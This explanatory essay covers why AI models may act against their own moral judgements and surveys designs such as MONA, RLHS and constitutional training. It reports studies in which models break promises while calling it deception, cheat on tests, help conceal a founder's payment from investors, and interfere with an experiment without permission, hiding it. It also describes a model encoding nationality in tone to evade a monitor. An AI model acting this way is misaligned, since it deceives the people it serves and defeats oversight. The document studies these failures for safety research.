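Højmark and colleagues' study of OpenAI's o3 suggests why a system might judge an act wrong and still do it. As reward training went on, whether o3 kept a promise depended more on what it had learned about its grader.

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. They again used documents in which two parties wanted opposite things, this time with four versions of o3. When one party was the grader, later versions sided with it more, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on average over 14 coding tests, though the evidence was mixed on some of them. When neither party was the grader, how often o3 sided with each changed comparatively little, so reward training seems to have made o3 more responsive to its grader in particular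 rather than to authority in general.

The researchers repeated the honesty experiment with a task that tempts the model to falsify a regulatory report, and again the late version's conduct depended much more on what it believed about the grader. They also compared original models with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the coding style of the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to cheat.

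One record from the promise experiment comes close to Davidson's case, because the verdict and the conduct it condemned appear in the same run. In its reasoning, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, and concluded that the correct action was to admit that it couldn't finish. It then predicted that the grader would fail this answer, described what it was about to do as explicit deception, and broke the promise. But the researchers chose this record because it was striking, and "correct" in it seems to mean what the leadership wants rather than what is right.

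These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they show what reward training alone can do, but not how the released model behaved.

### Cheating on tasks

Evaluators have repeatedly found models cheating on tasks, a milder wrong than attacking a stranger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models sometimes cheated even though they could say, when asked, that the user didn't want this. Højmark and colleagues cite a later METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model on its standard setup. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

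A cheating rate alone doesn't measure the gap between what a model judges wrong and what it does. A model may never cheat because it has learned to avoid certain acts without forming any judgment about them, or cheat constantly because it doesn't recognise what it does as cheating. METR's finding is more relevant here because it compares what models do with what they can state about it.

### Why might a correct verdict fail to guide conduct?

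There are at least three possible explanations for why a model might do what it judges wrong. Reward training may have given it a stronger tendency to finish tasks, which overrides its verdict. The model may be able to reach the verdict, but not while it is busy with a task, much like Aristotle's drunk. Or the verdict may be only a form of words that the model has learned to produce when people ask moral questions, unconnected to how it acts.

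Experiments could help to tell them apart:

| Experiment | Reward training overrides the verdict | The verdict isn't called up | The verdict is only talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make the model assess the harm in the middle of the task, then let it continue | It usually continues | It usually stops | It usually continues |
| Strengthen its internal representation of harm while it is acting | It stops if the change is large enough | It stops | Its answers change but its conduct doesn't |
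| Measure the gap at several points in reward training | The gap grows | The gap depends more on how absorbing the task is | The gap is there from the start |

The o3 results are the best evidence that reward training can override other considerations, because when researchers changed what the model believed about its grader, its conduct changed too. The results also fit the prediction in the last row. However, nobody asked each version of o3 for a separate moral verdict, so the experiment measured conduct better than it measured the gap between verdict and conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no details of Mythos 5's training and call their evidence indirect.

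The differences between models count against the simple explanation that reward training always overrides moral verdicts. The models have presumably all had a great deal of this training, yet the rate at which they tried to deliver malicious code ranged from 0% to 60%. Some of the low rates may reflect suspicion of a test. The choice of reward probably matters too, since rewards are only proxies for what developers want, and some penalize misconduct better than others.

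The models' written reasoning gives the second explanation some support. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a simulated fraud. GPT-5.5 was working for a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. It sent investors a misleading notice, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and deleted the line that recorded it. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. In another run of the same scenario, it refused to send the notice because the figure would mislead investors, so it could evidently recognise the problem but didn't always do so.

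However, a model can consider something without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training runs of Opus 4.8, even though there was no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's reasoning. Forgetting is also a poor explanation for Mythos 5's conduct in the runs with 16 additions, since the summary it was working from continued to include the fact that the maintainer was real. In some runs, it considered the possibility of harm in its reasoning but went ahead after supposing that the scene was probably staged.

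The view that the verdicts are only talk resembles Hare's account of the "inverted commas" use of moral words. It would explain why the gap in several models shrank when the researchers reworded the question, and why some older models gave up their moral answers in response to a note that contained no argument. Yu and colleagues showed that strengthening the internal direction for a moral concern changes a model's answers to a questionnaire. But those answers are also talk. Strengthening the direction while a model carries out a task would settle the point.

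Yet a model's moral judgments sometimes seem to affect what it does. Opus 5 and several other models usually gave harm or scope as their reason for stopping, although a stated reason may not be the real one. In a third run of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped to send the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues also tested models in a simulated laboratory whose next experiment would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The scenario presented Gemini 3.1 Pro as having already objected on welfare grounds. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them, for instance by secretly replacing the experiment's data with zeros.

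Lynch and colleagues were deliberately looking for failures, so these counts don't show how often models behave like this in ordinary use. But they are good evidence that a model's objections sometimes influence what it does. The most plausible account of Mythos 5's behavior combines the first two explanations. Pressure to finish the task changed which facts the model accepted, so its judgment about harming real people no longer seemed to apply. Gemini's failure was different because it acted on its objection and deceived the people it was working for.

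## How can machines be built to judge an act before its outcome?

A care-home robot asked to hide a sedative in a resident's food can refuse because the act is wrong only if it judges the act before the resident eats. That judgment could come from a rule its designers wrote, an overseer's opinion of similar acts, a reason it learned from an earlier mistake, or a comparison of possible results. The source affects which wrongs the robot will miss.

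### Rules, learning and mixtures

In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) arrange designs for moral machines on a scale. At the top-down end, experts write moral rules and the machine obeys them. Regulators can read the rules and penalise breaches. But "do no harm" means different things in an operating theatre and a kitchen, and rules can conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot stands still while its human colleagues are in danger, because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws.

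In a purely bottom-up approach, the machine infers what people value from their behaviour, ratings or writing, without being given any principles. This can capture values that are hard to put into words. For example, people have made language models less toxic by ranking their answers, without defining toxicity for every possible sentence. But the machine needs many examples, may exploit a flawed reward, and can learn bad values if someone tampers with its data.

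Tennant and colleagues recommend mixtures, in which designers state a moral principle and the machine learns from experience how to act on it. For example, designers could subtract 10 from the robot's reward whenever it deceives a resident. People can see the principle and argue about it, and nobody has to list every food that could hide a tablet. Tennant and colleagues also cite Railton's suggestion that ethics may be harder to remove from a machine that learned it along with everything else than from one whose designers added it at the end.

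The designers of a mixture might still choose a bad principle, or the machine might misapply a good one. Tennant and colleagues also leave open whose values the principle should express. Designers must also decide what the machine should learn from, and two methods from 2025 differ on whether the people who rate an act should see its outcome.

### Approving an act without waiting for its results

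Suppose the care-home robot writes in Monday's log that a resident seems confused. On Tuesday, staff who have read the log let the robot hide her sedative, and it earns a reward because everyone sleeps well. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits some of that reward to Monday's note, so the robot may learn to write such notes about residents who aren't confused. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two acts, none of which would have earned the reward alone.

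Their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what the agent tries to maximise:

- In ordinary training, it maximises the reward now plus the expected total of later rewards.
- In MONA, it maximises the reward now plus an overseer's approval of the act.

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the act will be, made without seeing its results. The agent is now rewarded for Monday's note only if the overseer thinks the note is good. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can understand why each step is useful.

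Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed them. A model asked for a program that recognises prime numbers could write tests that used only primes, then write a program that always returns yes. With ordinary training, the model learned tricks like this. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

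In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but writing that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

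The monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still put the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

In the third setting, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a grid. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each move, and the game ends once a camera detects a box going in. If one box takes 5 moves, the agent earns 0.95. If it first blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both boxes in, which might take 15 moves, it earns 1.85. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original project's data, that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and one trained with MONA never did.

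However, the overseer in that test was a calculation based on the behaviour the researchers wanted, so it already contained the right answer. Heath replaced it with an overseer that learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended job only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. This agent may not have had time to learn, because Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original project used about a million.

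MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each rewritten loan application on the decision a separate, fixed model then made from it. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its rewrites, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also can't stop a bad act that takes only one step if the overseer wrongly approves it. It would discourage the false note on Monday, but if the overseer sees nothing wrong with hiding a tablet in yoghurt, the robot will learn to do that. It also rules out good plans that nobody understands in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

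For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour people could usually detect and fix before it did serious damage. That advice looks less safe now that, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports, an OpenAI agent has hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

### Judging an act after a simulated outcome

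Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the problem is relying on people's forecasts. Companies often train chatbots on ratings that people give straight after a conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess, so it gets higher ratings by raising people's hopes than by helping them.

In Liang and colleagues' main example, a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see all the specifications, and none of the televisions is 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were, while one trained with their method said that none was.

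The method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works as follows:

1. The chatbot gives its advice.
2. A simulated customer decides what to buy.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the feature the customer needed.
4. The rater sees this result and then rates the conversation.

The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because its claims don't change what the simulation shows about the television. According to Liang and colleagues, this is true even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

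They measured the customer's true benefit on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so somebody who pays £2,000 when £1,500 would have been enough scores 0.75. Language models acted as customers and raters during training, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots:

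| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the results, participants liked the two chatbots about equally, so immediate ratings would not have revealed that one was misleading its customers. But the participants were shopping for features the researchers had assigned them, and may have been easier to fool than people spending their own money on something they wanted.

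### Should raters see what happens next?

In a brief discussion of RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues describe the flattery it corrects as a single-step problem and argue that showing raters outcomes encourages multi-step hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they would keep using forecasts and find other ways to detect flattery.

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from how closely the measured outcome matched what people wanted. In the shop, raters saw whether the television was 8K, which was almost exactly what the customer cared about, and the chatbot couldn't change the television. In the loan experiment, the measured outcome was how well the decisions matched the data, but the researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality. A better view of the results helps only if they are a good guide to what matters and the agent can't tamper with them.

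Either method could lead someone to approve the sedative wrongly. A rater who saw only a simulation of the resident sleeping well would approve, but a nurse who knew about the refusal would not. The nurse might approve, however, if the robot described its plan as helping the resident to settle. She would see her mistake if a simulation showed the tablet going into the yoghurt.

MONA is the better choice when the overseer understands the act itself but measurements could mislead her, as in long tasks where the agent can affect those measurements. RLHS is better when an act is good or bad mainly because of its results, and the main danger is that the system will talk people into false expectations. A designer could combine them by showing raters a simulation and asking them to judge both the act and its results. Farquhar and colleagues would consider this less safe than a pure forecast, because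 a more accurate simulation of the plan's results brings the agent's incentives closer to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Training on written principles

Both methods need people to rate many acts. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which replaces many of those ratings with a written list of principles. A language model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and these choices provide the reward for further training.

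Suppose a night worker asks how to disguise the taste of a crushed sedative, and the model suggests honey. If one of its principles is not to help anyone deceive a patient, the model can recognise that the suggestion breaks this principle and write a refusal. It can do this before any patient has been drugged and without anyone having rated the request. But the principle doesn't mention honey, so the model has to recognise the deception using what it has learned from human writing. Language models sometimes miss deception that nobody points out to them, so a model could fail to apply a good principle where it is most needed.

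OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of an act, which requires judging it in advance.

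OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that models should follow instead of acting on their own judgement of what benefits humanity. OpenAI sets the limits, developers give instructions within them, and users give instructions within the limits set by both. So the night worker's request would carry some weight, but it couldn't override a limit set by OpenAI or the care home's software company.

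In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers that are too obvious. An example in which every value supports the same answer doesn't teach a model what to do when values conflict. Mowshowitz also notes that the Model Spec still consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character.

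Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new structure of OpenAI's ethics manual is meant to explain why a model should behave as it does, and that OpenAI is exploring ways to train models to understand the manual's principles. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the manual.

A model will plausibly handle new cases better if it learns why an act is wrong. A robot that knows an act was wrong because the person refused is less likely to conclude that the yoghurt was the problem. But the evidence for this is limited. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training o3 on written principles against secretly withholding or distorting information, and on reasoning that referred to those principles. The rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests that differed from the training. However, the training also used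 rewards, and afterwards the model was more likely to recognise when it was being tested, so the fall doesn't show that the explanations made the difference.

Training on rewards without explanations also sometimes generalizes well. Liang and colleagues trained a model only on shopping conversations, and it became more accurate on general tests for invented facts. Its average score was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before this training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by training two copies of a model on the same rated acts and giving only one of them the reasons for the ratings. They could then test both on cases where the reason and a superficial resemblance support different judgments, such as when a resident has asked for her tablet in yoghurt.

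### Agents that store reasons

A model given explained principles has to work out what they imply. *Acting for the Right Reasons* describes an agent that stores each reason separately, so that people can inspect it. The paper's example is a robot rewarded for delivering parcels quickly across a narrow bridge over a river. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes them into the water. People also sometimes fall in on their own, and they will drown unless the robot pulls them out.

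The robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from a moral judge, who can be a person or a program:

1. Somebody falls in, and the robot carries on with its delivery. The judge tells it that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The robot stores the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them".
2. It pushes somebody off the bridge. The judge tells it that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge, and it stores "if someone is on the bridge, wait".
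3. Later, one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the way. The robot can't follow both rules and has no ranking for them, so it picks one at random. Suppose it waits.
4. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the drowning person. It already has that rule, so it now ranks it above the rule about waiting.

From then on, before each move, the robot uses its rules to exclude every option that conflicts with its duty, and its reward-trained policy chooses from the rest. A quick delivery can't outweigh a rescue, however large its reward. By contrast, the errand robot that lost 3.6 for each theft would still steal for an errand worth 5.

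The robot can then apply these rules on a bridge it has never seen. In the care home, a judge could say that the robot should have left the tablet out of the yoghurt because the resident had refused to take it. The stored rule would also cover putting a refused tablet in soup. But the robot has no rules until it makes its first mistake, real or simulated.

The robot also needs to recognise the relevant facts, and the paper assumes that it can. Suppose a lifeguard has almost reached the drowning person, so the robot ought to wait for the person on the bridge to cross. If the robot can't recognise lifeguards, the judge can only tell it to wait because someone is on the bridge. The robot would then rank waiting above rescuing and also rank rescuing above waiting, even though both corrections were right. If it can recognise lifeguards, it can store a new rule about them and rank that rule highest.

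*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* presents the first working version of such an agent. To obey a prohibition, such as not pushing people, the agent only has to rule out certain moves. A task such as rescuing somebody requires reaching them in time, so the agent uses a separate network trained for rescues. In simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned moral rules from the judge and acted on them.

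The study suggests that a robot would arguably be reasoning soundly if it pushed one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. Many people would disagree, since most condemn pushing a man off a footbridge to save five. The cases differ somewhat, because the robot might be able to pull both people out. But that depends on its chances of reaching each of them in time, and a fixed ranking of rules ignores probabilities. The study acknowledges this weakness and considers ranking reasons by expected outcomes.

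### Could the choice be defended afterwards?

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that takes probabilities into account. It uses hypothetical retrospection, an idea from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. Before choosing a plan, the planner goes through each way it could turn out and checks whether somebody looking back could fairly object to the choice. An objection counts only if another plan looked better at the time. For instance, a company that spends its money on a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives can defend that choice even if the drug fails. If it had developed a beauty product instead, people could object that it gave up the chance to save lives.

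In Kolker and colleagues' main example, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the simplest version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

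Suppose each death counts as −10. Hal's chance of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so waiting has an expected value of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Stealing has an expected value of 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. If Hal waits and dies, somebody can object that stealing had a better expected value and might have saved him. That kind of objection isn't available if he steals and Carla dies, because waiting had a worse expected value. The planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that are open to objection, which gives 0.84 for waiting and 0 for stealing, so it chooses stealing.

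Adding a second moral theory can change which plan the planner chooses. If theft is always wrong and this counts as much as the deaths do, every outcome of stealing is open to objection. Stealing then scores 1, which is worse than the unchanged 0.84 for waiting, so between these two plans the planner would wait. In a longer version, with ten-minute steps and a chance that the police would catch Hal, the planner stole the insulin even with a rule against theft. When the rule allowed theft with compensation, the planner left as much money as it could. When Carla's life took priority over Hal's, it waited at home.

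This method avoids outcome bias because a bad result doesn't count against a choice that looked best at the time. But when it uses only one theory that scores outcomes, it always picks the plan with the highest expected value, because nobody can object to a plan if no other looked better. Kolker and colleagues say maximising expected value can give disagreeable results, yet their planner departs from it only when it uses more than one theory or has limits such as a budget.

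Somebody also has to supply the planner's probabilities, list the possible outcomes and rank the theories. The longer version of Hal's problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect computation to grow exponentially with problem size, so they recommend the planner for small problems that deserve careful ethical scrutiny.

### Who answers for harm that no verdict covered?

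All of these designs leave gaps. The delivery robot had no rule about drowning when it let the first person drown. *Acting for the Right Reasons* distinguishes the reasons an agent has from the reasons there are. The robot didn't go against any moral reason it had, but there was an excellent reason to stop.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called cases like this a "responsibility gap". People are usually responsible for what a machine does because they control it and can predict its behaviour. Nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning, so Matthias thought it might be unfair to blame anyone for some of the harm it does.

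The gap is often smaller than it looks, because designers can foresee a type of failure without foreseeing the particular act. Anyone who puts a robot with no moral rules next to a river can predict that it will ignore somebody in trouble. Where the verdicts come from also suggests who was in the best position to notice that one was missing:

| Design | Where the advance verdict comes from | Who could best have foreseen a gap |
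| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | The people who wrote them | The same people |
| MONA | An overseer's forecast | The overseer, and whoever decided how much the agent could do in one step |
| RLHS | A rater who has seen a simulated outcome | Whoever decided what the simulation would show |
| Written principles | The principles, as the model interprets them | The developer who tested those interpretations |
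| Agent that stores reasons | Corrections from a moral judge | Whoever chose the facts it can recognise |
| Planner using hypothetical retrospection | Predictions and moral theories | Whoever supplied the probabilities and ranked the theories |

Hansson's question also applies to the care-home robot's designers. If the robot hides a sedative because they gave it no way to represent refusal, could they defend having put it to work? They probably could not, because residents often refuse medicine. They could have made the robot ask a nurse about unfamiliar acts, or tested it in simulated refusals first. They would be equally at fault if the resident slept well and never found out.

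In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even without proof that they were careless. But it generally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

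Sometimes nobody could have known that an act would cause harm. Suppose a resident asks the robot for her usual tablet and has a severe reaction to it because of an allergy that no test had found. The robot didn't judge it wrong to give her the tablet, and a good nurse wouldn't have either. The home should look after her and may decide to compensate her, but nobody did anything wrong by giving her the tablet.
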